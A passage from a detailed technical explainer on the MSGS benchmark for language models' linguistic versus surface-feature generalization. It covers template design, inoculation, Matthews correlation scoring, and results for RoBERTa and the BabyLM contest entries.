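| Test: "sold this barn were worrying" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test: "were selling the barn had worried" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
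| Auxiliary: "sold the barn were worrying" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Auxiliary: "were selling this barn had worried" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the test sentences, the first-verb rule gives the same labels as the rule about "the". If a classifier used the first-verb rule, a tester who looked only at those sentences would wrongly conclude that it had followed "the". The first-verb rule mislabels both auxiliary sentences. MSGS also makes this rule harder to learn by using several training templates that put the clauses in different places.

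### Safeguards against other shortcuts

A high test score is evidence that a classifier learned the linguistic rule only if it couldn't have reached that score some other way. The main protection is that the training and test sentences come from separate templates. Warstadt and colleagues note that classifiers tested on the kind of sentences they were trained on can score perfectly even on arbitrary tasks with random labels. Such a classifier might recognise a template, or a key part of one, without learning any rule that extends to new sentences.

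Surface features also need protection against memorisation. Sentences in the word-order task generally have four places for words like "the", "a" and "this", so "the" can come before "a" in six ways, such as in places 1 and 2 or places 2 and 4. Some of these arrangements occur only in training and the others only in the test, so a classifier that had memorised particular positions would fail.

Even with new templates, a classifier could succeed by memorising words that appear in both training and test sentences. It could learn a list of irregular verbs, such as "sang" and "slept", without connecting them to the past tense. Warstadt and colleagues therefore split the verbs in the morphology task into separate training and test lists, and did the same with the adjectives and with the control and raising predicates. A classifier that has seen "sang" labelled 1 then has to recognise "wept" as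 the same kind of verb.

MSGS takes two smaller precautions with its negative examples. In the morphology task, sentences labelled 0 contain only plural present-tense forms such as "smile". If they also contained "smiles" or "have smiled", a classifier could identify some of them by the "-s" or the "have". In the adjective task, an adjective at the end of a sentence is always a single lower-case word, as in "Maria was brave", whereas a name would begin with a capital and most noun phrases have more than one word. The test sentences include some that end in a single noun, such as "mayor", to catch a classifier that has learned to look for one lower-case word.

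A classifier could also fail because a word is new to it. To prevent this, Warstadt and colleagues checked that the stem of every word in their vocabulary occurs in their models' pretraining text.

The control tasks test whether a model can detect a feature. Their test sets also use new templates, and new words where the feature depends on vocabulary. The pass mark is a Matthews correlation of 0.7, which corresponds to about 85% accuracy if a classifier makes both kinds of error equally often. If a model failed the adjective control, Warstadt and colleagues excluded its results on the five ambiguous tasks with adjectives from their overall figures. They applied this filter separately for each learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network's weights.

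A model that passes both controls may still detect one feature more easily than the other, and Lovering and colleagues found that such differences affect how readily a network learns to ignore a misleading cue. They trained small networks from scratch to label sequences of ten numbers. At first, every sequence labelled 1 contained both the feature that defined the label and a misleading cue, the number 2. Then they replaced a share of the training data with sequences that contained a 2 but had the label 0. When the defining feature was the presence of the number 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2, replacing 0.1% of the data eliminated the network's errors. When the label depended on whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network still made errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the cue.

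A model that passes both controls in MSGS might likewise follow capital letters mainly because they are much easier to detect than irregular verbs. The test would still show which rule the model adopts. But passing the controls doesn't distinguish a preference for surface features from the greater ease of learning them, and Lovering and colleagues regard ease of detection as one cause of the preference.

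### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) developed *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to explain why models failed on specially designed hard tests. They took a model already trained on ordinary data, trained it further on a small number of the hard examples, and then tested it on both kinds. If it did well on both, the original data had probably lacked variety. If neither score changed, the weakness was probably in the model itself. If performance on the ordinary data fell, that suggested the two sets of data conflicted in some way.

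They tried this on models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. One hard test added the empty phrase "and true is true" to the second sentence. Training on 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the original training set, recovered over 90% of the accuracy one model had lost. Misspelled words remained about as difficult after the extra training.

However, quick improvement can be misleading. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but performance on the ordinary data dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve over 80% of that test, so the model had probably learned such rules instead of arithmetic. For example, 35% of the test's items had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label.

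In MSGS, Warstadt and colleagues mix the inoculation examples into the training set from the start. They replace 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 ambiguous sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%). Even at 1%, a classifier that relies on the word "the" is right on 99% of its training examples. It could reach 100% by memorising the exceptions, but this would not help on the test, which uses new sentences.

Varying the number of contrary examples lets researchers compare models that all follow the surface rule when the data are fully ambiguous. If one model switches to the linguistic rule after 10 contrary examples and another needs 100, the first has the stronger linguistic bias. Warstadt and colleagues add that partly ambiguous data are more realistic, because ordinary training data often contain some evidence against a simple surface rule. But once the training set contains contrary examples, the result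 measures how much evidence a model needs to give up the surface rule, not which rule it chooses when both fit the data equally well.

Liu and colleagues warn that inoculation is uninformative if nearly all the added examples have the same label, because a model can just learn to give that label. MSGS avoids this by generating inoculation sentences in pairs, one labelled 1 and the other 0. Each pair also contradicts the surface rule in both directions, since the sentence labelled 1 lacks "the" and the sentence labelled 0 contains it. Lovering and colleagues' added examples contradicted the surface rule only in the second way, by having the cue with the label 0.

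Each of the 20 ambiguous tasks has four versions, one with no inoculation and one for each of the three doses. Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned each model on these and the nine control tasks at three learning rates, which makes 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 rounds per model. They tested 13 models, for a total of 3,471 rounds.

### Limits of the design

The names of the features are much broader than what the tasks test. "Morphology" covers how words change their form, but the task tests only irregular past-tense verbs. "Lexical content" refers only to whether a sentence contains "the". A model might ignore "the" because it is so common in English, yet rely on a rarer and more informative word. Warstadt and colleagues say that the set is too small to support strong conclusions about which linguistic features a model favours.

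The BabyLM contest uses an even smaller selection. According to *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), it keeps the adjective, control and main-verb features and pairs them with the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a". That leaves six ambiguous tasks and five control tasks, so an average from BabyLM can't be compared with one from the full set. In their report on the first contest, Warstadt and colleagues write that they first tried MSGS without fine-tuning, with no examples or a few in the prompt, but the baseline models often scored at chance. They concede that fine-tuning makes the results harder to attribute to the pretrained model alone. Entrants could also change the fine-tuning settings, which adds another possible difference between models.

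None of the four linguistic features directly tests the meanings of ordinary words. Warstadt and colleagues built a task that did, in which the label marked whether a sentence contained a pair of opposites, as in "The short boy met the tall girl". The sentences labelled 0 instead contained two words with similar meanings, or a word and its broader category. The task used 21 pairs of adjectives and 21 pairs of verbs, divided between training and test. They dropped the task because only RoBERTa-base, the model with by far the most pretraining, could pass the control task, and they excluded several other candidate features for similar reasons. These exclusions were sensible because a model can't show a preference for a feature it can't detect. But models detect the remaining features fairly easily, so a linguistic bias on these tasks doesn't necessarily extend to harder distinctions.

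Like BLiMP, MSGS contains many implausible sentences, such as one about a lawyer sinking canoes. Plausibility doesn't vary with any of the features, so it should not favour either rule. Still, these sentences are unlike most pretraining data, and a model could follow a different rule on ordinary text. MSGS also covers only English. In a language without a word for "the", three of the five surface features would have to change, and in a language with more verb endings, the form of a verb might be easier to detect.

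The main-verb task uses the same "-ing" verbs in training and test, so a classifier could learn that "regretting" tends to go with the label 1 and "breaking" with 0, without working out which verb is the main one. This would help on the test only to the extent that each verb tended to stay in the same kind of clause, which the change of templates makes less likely but doesn't rule out.

No choice of templates can exclude every other rule, and Warstadt and Bowman discuss this limitation in their own experiments. In their task on yes/no questions, a classifier could have recognised the acceptable sentences by phrases like "who is", the same cue that accounted for most of the bigram model's success. Warstadt and Bowman blocked this cue by including acceptable questions in which another verb follows "who", as in "Has the man who left seen the dog?" In their task on words like "any", six of the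 20 classifiers consistently followed a rule other than the two being tested, grouping together the sentences in which such a word came near the end.

Warstadt and Bowman argue that an unknown surface rule is unlikely to imitate the structural rule in several tasks at once. A classifier can label a pair of test sentences in four ways: both 1, both 0, or one of each in either order. If an arbitrary surface rule led to each of these equally often, it would match the structural rule with probability 1/4. The probability of a match in at least three of their four tasks would then be

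4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.05

This calculation treats the tasks as independent. But two of the four moved a relative clause from the subject in training to the object in the test, so a single cue related to that change could have affected both. The same problem could arise in MSGS, where each linguistic feature appears in five ambiguous tasks. A classifier that learns an unintended way to detect the main verb may use it in all five, so five high scores for one feature are weaker evidence than five independent successes.

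## How the Matthews correlation scores the choice between rules

After fine-tuning on an ambiguous MSGS task, a classifier labels each test sentence 1 or 0. Warstadt and colleagues define the linguistic bias score (LBS) as the Matthews correlation between these labels and the ones the linguistic rule would give. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

### From four counts to one score

Comparing a yes/no classifier with the correct labels gives four counts:

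| Correct label | Classifier gives 1 | Classifier gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| 0 | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines them:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of ones and zeros. Brian Matthews used it in 1975 to compare the predicted and observed structure of lysozyme, an enzyme, from the virus T4. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, trace its use in machine learning to a proposal by Baldi and colleagues in 2000.

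### CoLA and unequal classes

The score is most useful when one label is much more common than the other, as in the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), described in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018). CoLA contains 10,657 English sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, usually according to the author who published it. Unlike BLiMP, CoLA requires a judgment on each sentence by itself.

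Since 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable, a program that labels everything acceptable has an accuracy of 70.5% without having learned anything about English. F1, another common measure, gives this program an even better score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 0.83

The formula leaves out the true negatives, and this program has none.

The Matthews correlation of a constant answer is 0/0, because TN and FN are both zero. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros with a tiny number ε and let it shrink toward 0. The numerator shrinks in proportion to ε but the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so the ratio approaches 0. By this convention, a constant answer scores 0, which is also the average score for random labels, whatever the mix of classes.

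Two of the classifiers that Warstadt, Singh and Bowman tested had almost the same accuracy on CoLA, 72.8% and 72.6%, but their Matthews correlations were 0.196 and 0.278. If 71.3% of the test sentences were acceptable, as in the larger set they came from, these figures imply that the first classifier recognised about 16% of the unacceptable sentences and the second about 39%, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show. For comparison, five doctoral students in linguistics agreed with CoLA's labels 86.1% of the time on average, with a correlation of 0.697. Newer collections of this kind, such as *QFrCoLA* (2025) for Quebec French, still report both measures.

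### The formula for equal classes

MSGS test sets don't have this imbalance, because each eight-sentence set supplies one test sentence labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The formula then becomes much simpler. Let each class contain n sentences, and suppose the classifier is right on a share a of the 1s and a share b of the 0s. These shares are its hit rates. The four counts are

TP = an, FN = (1 − a)n, TN = bn, FP = (1 − b)n

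and the numerator is

n²[ab − (1 − a)(1 − b)] = n²(a + b − 1)

In the denominator, TP + FN and TN + FP both equal n. The other two sums are TP + FP = n(1 + a − b) and TN + FN = n(1 − a + b). Multiplying all four and taking the square root gives n²√(1 − (a − b)²). After n² cancels,

MCC = (a + b − 1) / √(1 − (a − b)²)

Accuracy is (a + b)/2, so the numerator is 2 × accuracy − 1. When the hit rates are equal, the denominator is 1 and the score is 2 × accuracy − 1.

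Suppose a classifier is right on 96% of the 1s and 94% of the 0s. The numerator is 0.90 and the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the score is 0.90. Now suppose it is right on 90% of the 1s but only 30% of the 0s, which makes its accuracy 60%. The numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the score is 0.25. A classifier that was right on 60% of both classes would have the same accuracy but score 0.20.

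Uneven errors therefore move the score further from zero, and the effect is largest, in relative terms, when accuracy is near 50%:

| Accuracy | MCC, errors spread evenly | MCC, all errors in one class |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The same effect makes the pass mark of 0.7 on the control tasks slightly easier to reach. A classifier that labels every 1 correctly can reach it by labelling only 66% of the 0s correctly, which gives an accuracy of 83% instead of the usual 85%.

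### Why −1 is not a failure

A Matthews correlation of −1 means that every label was wrong. On MSGS test sentences, it is also one of the experiment's two clear outcomes, because it shows that the classifier learned the surface rule, or some other rule that gives the same labels. The two features conflict in every test sentence, so the surface rule gives the label 1 to exactly those sentences that the linguistic rule labels 0. A classifier that always follows the surface rule therefore has hit rates of a = 0 and b = 0, and the formula gives −1. A classifier that had learned nothing would score about 0.

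Intermediate scores are symmetric too. If a tester scored the same labels against the surface rule instead, the hit rates would become 1 − b and 1 − a. The numerator would change from a + b − 1 to 1 − a − b, and the denominator would stay the same. A score of 0.25 would become −0.25, so scores equally far from zero show equally strong preferences, whichever rule they favor.

This reading applies only to the ambiguous tasks. On a control task, a low score does mean failure.

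### What a score near zero can hide

Warstadt and colleagues interpret an LBS of 0 as showing neither bias. Several different kinds of behaviour produce this score, including following a rule that combines the two features. Each sentence in the ambiguous training data has both features or neither. A classifier could therefore fit the data perfectly by giving the label 1 only if the main verb is in the "-ing" form *and* the sentence contains "the", or by giving it if *either* condition holds.

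Each test sentence has exactly one of the two features. The "and" rule labels all of them 0, and the "or" rule labels all of them 1. Either way, the Matthews correlation is undefined and is set to 0 by convention, although the classifier has learned a rule that uses both features.

The auxiliary sentences, in which the features agree, help to separate these cases:

| What the classifier does | Test sentences with only the linguistic feature | Test sentences with only the surface feature | LBS | Auxiliary accuracy |
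|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the linguistic rule | all 1 | all 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Follows the surface rule | all 0 | all 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Guesses | half 1 | half 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Follows an unrelated third feature | half 1 | half 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Follows each rule on half of the items | half 1 | half 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Requires both features ("and") | all 0 | all 0 | 0 by convention | 100% |
| Requires either feature ("or") | all 1 | all 1 | 0 by convention | 100% |

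The third feature in the table matches the labels in the training templates but varies independently of both rules in the test templates. Auxiliary accuracy can't distinguish a classifier that uses this feature from one that guesses, so a researcher would have to examine which sentences the classifier labels 1. A third feature can also produce a score far from zero if it happens to match one of the rules in the test templates, as the form of the first verb did in the sentences about the barn.

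When auxiliary accuracy is high and the LBS is near 0, the share of test sentences labelled 1 distinguishes three possibilities. The share is 0% for the "and" rule, 100% for the "or" rule, and 50% for a classifier that follows the linguistic rule half of the time and the surface rule the other half. In the last case, breaking the score down by template might show that the classifier follows each rule in different kinds of sentence.

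If a classifier only mixes the two rules and guesses otherwise, the two sets of sentences even reveal the proportions. Let it follow the linguistic rule on a share p of the items and the surface rule on a share q, and guess evenly on the rest. Its LBS is then p − q. On the auxiliary sentences both rules give the right label, so the Matthews correlation there is p + q. Solving for the shares gives

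p = (auxiliary MCC + LBS) / 2

q = (auxiliary MCC − LBS) / 2

Two classifiers with the same LBS can differ in how often they follow either rule. With an LBS of 0.2 and an auxiliary score of 0.8, a classifier follows the linguistic rule on 50% of the items and the surface rule on 30%, and guesses on 20%. With the same LBS and an auxiliary score of 0.2, it follows the linguistic rule on 20%, never follows the surface rule, and guesses on 80%.

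Inoculation examples are evidence against the combined rules, but weaker evidence than they are against the surface rule. The surface rule gets all of these examples wrong. The "and" rule gets half of them right, those with only the surface feature, and the "or" rule gets the other half right. When 1% of the training data are inoculation examples, either combined rule still fits 99.5% of the data, compared with 99% for the surface rule. If a classifier's score rises from −1 to 0 as the share of inoculation examples increases, the classifier may therefore have added a condition to its surface rule without yet relying more on the linguistic feature than on the surface one.

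### Averages over runs

Fine-tuning the same model twice can produce two classifiers that follow different rules, so an average score across runs can be misleading. If five of ten runs score 1 and the other five score −1, the average is 0, the same as for ten runs that all guess. If six score 1 and four score −1, the average of 0.2 looks like a weak linguistic preference. In both cases, every classifier follows one rule without exception.

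The standard deviation distinguishes runs split evenly between 1 and −1, where it is 1, from runs that all score 0, where it is 0. Warstadt and colleagues also plot the distribution of scores for each amount of pretraining and inoculation, and show every run as a separate point for each pair of features. An average over tasks can mislead in the same way as an average over runs, since a model might follow the linguistic rule when the surface feature is sentence length and the surface rule when it is capital letters.

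### The dispute over the metric

Chicco and Jurman recommend the Matthews correlation over accuracy and F1 for all scientific fields. One of their invented examples has 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones. The classifier labels 90 of the sick patients and all 9 healthy ones as sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its Matthews correlation is −0.03.

Their case against accuracy is much weaker when the classes are the same size. In another of their examples, a classifier tested on 50 sick and 50 healthy people recognises 47 of the sick but only 5 of the healthy. Its accuracy of 0.52 and Matthews correlation of 0.07 both show that it is poor, and only its F1 of 0.66 makes it look passable.

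F1 would also suit MSGS badly because it changes when the two labels are swapped, whereas accuracy and the Matthews correlation stay the same. For the classifier that was right on 90% of the 1s and 30% of the 0s, F1 is 0.69, but it would be 0.43 with the labels swapped. The labels in MSGS are arbitrary, so a measure of bias should not depend on which class is called 1.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the two hit rates, is a stronger alternative. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, object that it can be high even when most predictions of one kind are wrong. In their example, a classifier is right on 90% of 100,000 positive cases and 90% of 10 negative ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.90. But only nine of the 10,009 cases it labels negative are actually negative, and its Matthews correlation is 0.03.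 According to Chicco and colleagues, the Matthews correlation is the only measure they compare for which a high score means that the classifier recognises most cases in each class and that most of its predictions of each kind are right.

The drawback is that the score depends on the mix of classes as well as on the classifier. Zhu (2020), in *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset*, argues that it deteriorates too much on unequal classes to be suitable for them. Chicco and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In one of their examples, a classifier with hit rates of 80% on both classes scores 0.6 when the classes are equal but only 0.3 when 5% of the cases are positive. A worse classifier, with hit rates of 70%, scores 0.4 on equal classes, so it appears better than the first one does on the unequal set. For comparing results between data sets,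 and for measuring how close a classifier is to guessing, they recommend balanced accuracy or informedness, which is the sum of the two hit rates minus 1. They still prefer the Matthews correlation by default.

This part of the dispute hardly affects MSGS, where the classes are always the same size and balanced accuracy therefore equals accuracy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compared the measures over 231 combinations of hit rates with equal-sized classes, leaving out classifiers worse than a trivial one. Accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the Matthews correlation.

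Errors in the labels can distort any of these measures. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated imperfect reference labels and found that a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a fairly high Matthews correlation. This is a real concern for CoLA, because 13% of the labels in the sample judged by the five doctoral students contradicted the majority's judgment. It is a much smaller concern for MSGS, because the program that generates each sentence also determines its features.

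Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, makes an objection that does apply to MSGS. Even with equal classes, the Matthews correlation favours classifiers that give one label much more often than the other. The denominator causes this, and it is what raised the score from 0.20 to 0.25 at 60% accuracy. The effect matters most for classifiers close to a combined rule. Suppose a classifier follows the "and" rule, except that it gives the label 1 to 2% of the test sentences that have only the linguistic feature. Its accuracy is 51% and its LBS is 0.10, five times the score of a classifier with the same accuracy but evenly spread errors.

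Opitz also criticises the Matthews correlation because an additional error can raise it. This happens only when the error comes from a case added to the data, which changes the mix of classes. When classifiers are scored on the same balanced test, correcting an error always raises the correlation.

Informedness would avoid the problem with uneven errors. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists it as ranging from −1 to 1, unaffected by the mix of classes, and undefined only if one class is missing from the data. On an MSGS test set it would give 1 for the linguistic rule, −1 for the surface rule and 0 for a constant label, without needing a convention for 0/0. It still could not distinguish a constant label from guessing. Opitz recommends reporting the hit rate for each class when there are few classes. For MSGS, the two rates would be 0 and 1 for the "and" rule, 1 and 0 for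 the "or" rule, and 0.5 and 0.5 for a classifier that guesses or divides its answers evenly between the two rules.

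## What MSGS found, from RoBERTa to the BabyLM contest

Warstadt and colleagues built MSGS to find out whether more pretraining makes a model more likely to follow a linguistic rule when a surface rule fits the same data. In 2020 they tested 13 versions of RoBERTa. They pretrained 12 themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and from books on the website Smashwords. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimated had been pretrained on about 30 billion words.

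To get the 12 models, Warstadt and colleagues trained 25 candidates on each of the three smaller amounts of text and 10 on the largest, then kept three with low perplexity from each group. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and is roughly the number of equally likely options that remain at each blank. It was above 130 for the models trained on 1 million words, about 11 for 10 million, about 5 for 100 million and about 4 for 1 billion.

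### How much contrary evidence each model needed

Most models scored close to 1 on most of the control tasks, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on the tasks for adjectives and for control predicates such as "eager". Pretraining on just 1 million words was enough for a classifier to learn to recognise an irregular past tense or the form of the main verb.

The ambiguous tasks gave a very different result. When the training data contained no contrary examples, the 12 smaller-scale models mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base often followed the linguistic rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. With inoculation, most models switched fairly abruptly at some dose (10, 30 or 100 contrary examples among the 10,000 training sentences):

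| Pretraining text | Without contrary examples | Dose at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | mostly surface | switch still incomplete at 100 examples |
| 10 million words | mostly surface | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million words | mostly surface | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion words | mostly surface | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | mixed | already partway through the switch at 0 |

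The doses are too far apart to show a difference between the models trained on 10 million words and those trained on 100 million, though the latter had half the perplexity. The models trained on 1 million words are also smaller than the others, with 45 million parameters instead of 125 million.

The task that set irregular past tenses against capital letters followed the same pattern. RoBERTa-base adopted the past-tense rule after only 10 contrary examples, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words did so reliably only after 100. The models trained on 1 million words eventually stopped following the capitals but never adopted the past-tense rule, which shows that evidence against a surface rule is not always enough to lead a classifier to the linguistic one.

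Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early, and that most of the text they need after that is for learning which features matter. The claim about early learning is less secure, because a control task supplies thousands of labelled examples and a classifier might learn the feature from those rather than from pretraining. All 13 models had some pretraining, so the study lacks a useful comparison with a network that had none. The claim about which features matter rests on the ambiguous tasks, where the models differed in how readily they adopted the linguistic rule after the same fine-tuning.

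### Strong and weak surface cues

Results differed greatly between surface features. Sentence length was a weak cue. Most of the models, including small ones, followed the linguistic rule rather than length even without contrary examples. Capital letters were the strongest cue, and the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" were also fairly strong.

An average over the 20 tasks therefore depends on which cues the designers chose. If MSGS had used several measures of length and no capital letters, the same models would have appeared to favor linguistic features much more. Warstadt and colleagues do not explain why length had so little influence. Length may be harder to learn than capitalization, since the classifier has to count words and find the cut-off, whereas a title-case sentence has capitals throughout. But the models also did very well on the control task for length, so they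 can learn it, even if it is harder.

RoBERTa-base stood out most in the tasks with "the". It was the only model that usually followed the linguistic feature there without any contrary examples. Warstadt and colleagues call this striking because "the" matched the labels perfectly, yet the classifier usually followed a linguistic rule, which could be as abstract as the form of a verb in a particular position. However, this finding rests on 12 fine-tuning runs of a single pretrained model, with three learning rates for each of four linguistic features.

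### Is there a data threshold?

Warstadt and colleagues suggest, based on the gap between 1 billion and 30 billion words, that pretraining is unlikely to help much with most applications below some "crucial data threshold", at least with the architectures of the time. ELMo and BERT, the first pretrained models to have major successes on practical language tasks, learned from amounts of text in or near that range. Such a threshold might explain why neural language models existed for years before pretraining them became useful.

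The MSGS results are weak evidence for a threshold. The number of contrary examples needed was already falling as training text increased from 1 million to 1 billion words, which looks more like gradual improvement. The experiments included no models trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and only one above that gap, RoBERTa-base. That model had also learned from news and web pages, which the other 12 had not, so the amount of text was not the only difference.

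Later results also count against the supposed link between a linguistic preference and practical usefulness. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) pretrained LTG-BERT models, a variant of BERT designed for small amounts of text, on about 400 million words from Wikipedia's most visited pages. For comparison, they ran the same tests on the original BERT, which had learned from over 3 billion words. The tests included GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, which measures whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage.

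| Model | MSGS | BLiMP | GLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million parameters | −0.10 | 85.6 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| LTG-BERT, 98 million | −0.47 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 91.2 |
| LTG-BERT, 28 million | −0.56 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 88.6 |
| LTG-BERT, 9 million | −0.55 | 73.4 | 75.2 | 81.1 |

The largest LTG-BERT, trained on less than a seventh as much text as BERT, matched it on GLUE and beat it on SQuAD, but followed surface rules considerably more. BERT had no overall preference for linguistic rules, even though it was one of the early successes that the threshold was meant to explain. Since LTG-BERT is a newer design, these results leave open whether the architectures of 2020 needed more data. But they show that a model can do just as well on such tasks with an MSGS score well below zero.

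Samuel and colleagues mainly asked whether a model learns more syntax if it can look up facts during pretraining instead of storing them. They gave some models a paraphrase of each passage to consult, then removed the paraphrases before testing. The largest model scored −0.37 on MSGS after this pretraining, compared with −0.47 without it. However, it also scored −0.37 when random text replaced half of the paraphrases, and the scores of the two smaller models changed by no more than 0.03. Their conclusion that looking things up improves syntax therefore gets little support from MSGS and rests more on other tests.

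### What the BabyLM headline score averages

The first BabyLM contest, in 2023, used only six ambiguous tasks and five control tasks from MSGS, without inoculation. The two surface features it kept, the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a", had both been fairly strong cues in 2020. The MSGS score made up 20% of an entry's final result.

In the main results, Warstadt and colleagues give each model one MSGS score, the mean over all 11 tasks. If C is the mean on the control tasks and A is the mean on the ambiguous ones, this headline score is

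(5C + 6A) / 11

The control tasks measure detection and the ambiguous tasks measure preference. A model that detects every feature perfectly gets a headline score of 5/11, or 0.45, if it has no preference, and −1/11, or −0.09, if it always follows the surface rule. A score of 0.25 therefore usually indicates a preference for surface features, although it looks like a mild linguistic preference.

An appendix to the same report gives the scores for the six ambiguous tasks separately. The headline scores and ambiguous means below come from those two published tables, and the control means are calculated from them using the formula above.

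| Model | Pretraining text | Headline score | Ambiguous tasks only | Control tasks only | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 86 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 85 |
| ELC-BERT, small | 10 million words | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 80 |
| Boot-BERT | 100 million words | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0.9 | 86 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.9 | 84 |
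| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | 0.24 | −0.37 | 1.0 | 87 |

All six headline scores are positive, but only two models had a positive mean on the tasks that measure preference. The six models rank in the same order in both columns, so the averaging hardly affects comparisons between them, but it can mislead anyone who reads the headline score as a linguistic bias score. The organisers write in the appendix that scores on the ambiguous tasks were largely negative, and conclude that models trained at this scale tend to prefer surface features.

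Contextualizer has the highest score. Its 100 million words of training data were cut into chunks and recombined in 40 different ways, so that each chunk appeared in many contexts. The organisers credit its success on MSGS to this data processing, and ELC-BERT's to its architecture. They also note that more pretraining text generally, but not always, raised the scores.

Llama 2 and RoBERTa-base are a problem for any simple account based on the amount of text. Both had seen hundreds or thousands of times as much as the contest entries, yet on average they followed the surface rule more than ELC-BERT did. The scores for each task show how little an average conveys:

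| Linguistic feature against surface feature | Contextualizer | ELC-BERT | Boot-BERT | Llama 2 | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control predicate, "the" | 0.88 | −0.51 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Control predicate, word order | 0.71 | −0.46 | −0.77 | 0.23 | −0.58 |
| Main verb, "the" | −0.32 | 0.71 | −0.99 | −0.77 | −0.95 |
| Main verb, word order | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.96 | −0.94 |
| Adjective, "the" | 0.21 | 0.46 | −0.34 | −0.19 | 0.36 |
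| Adjective, word order | −0.35 | −0.53 | −0.58 | −0.74 | −0.57 |

Llama 2, ELC-BERT and Boot-BERT each favored linguistic rules in some tests and surface rules in others. Llama 2 almost always followed the difference between "eager" and "likely" rather than the presence of "the", but it followed "the" rather than the form of the main verb. ELC-BERT did the reverse in both cases. Boot-BERT followed the form of the main verb when the alternative was word order, but ignored it when the alternative was "the".

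The −0.95 for RoBERTa-base is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 experiment, in which the same public model usually followed the linguistic feature in the tasks with "the". The BabyLM scores agree with the earlier results for control predicates and adjectives but strongly disagree for the main verb. The organisers' filter for rare words left about 7,300 training sentences for the main-verb task instead of 10,000, and they warn against comparing their results with those from the full data sets for this reason. The fine-tuning settings may also have differed. Even so, if such changes can reverse a clear preference, the preference depends on the whole procedure and not just on the pretrained model.

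### The same model, fine-tuned again

The contest's official scores do not show how much a model's results vary between fine-tuning runs. Charpentier and Samuel (2023) report this variation for their winning entry, ELC-BERT, in *Not all layers are equally as important*. In a standard transformer, each layer receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. ELC-BERT instead learns how much weight to give each earlier layer. Charpentier and Samuel fine-tuned it nine times on every task, using three learning rates and three random seeds (which set the random choices made during training).

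| Linguistic feature against surface feature | Official score | Mean of nine runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control predicate, "the" | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.29 |
| Control predicate, word order | −0.46 | −0.81 | 0.10 |
| Main verb, "the" | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| Main verb, word order | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Adjective, "the" | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Adjective, word order | −0.53 | −0.57 | 0.03 |
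| Mean | 0.10 | −0.26 | |

The average in the third row is almost exactly zero, but hardly any of the nine classifiers can have been neutral. The standard deviation is 0.88, close to the largest possible, so most of them followed one rule quite consistently, some the main verb and others the word "the". The same pretrained network can therefore lead to either rule, depending on the learning rate and the random seed. For the adjective and word order, every run gave nearly the same score.

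With the nine-run means, ELC-BERT's slight linguistic preference becomes a slight surface preference. Its mean on the control tasks was 0.88, so its headline score would have been (5 × 0.88 − 6 × 0.26) / 11, or about 0.26. Its official score was 0.47, and Llama 2's was 0.26.

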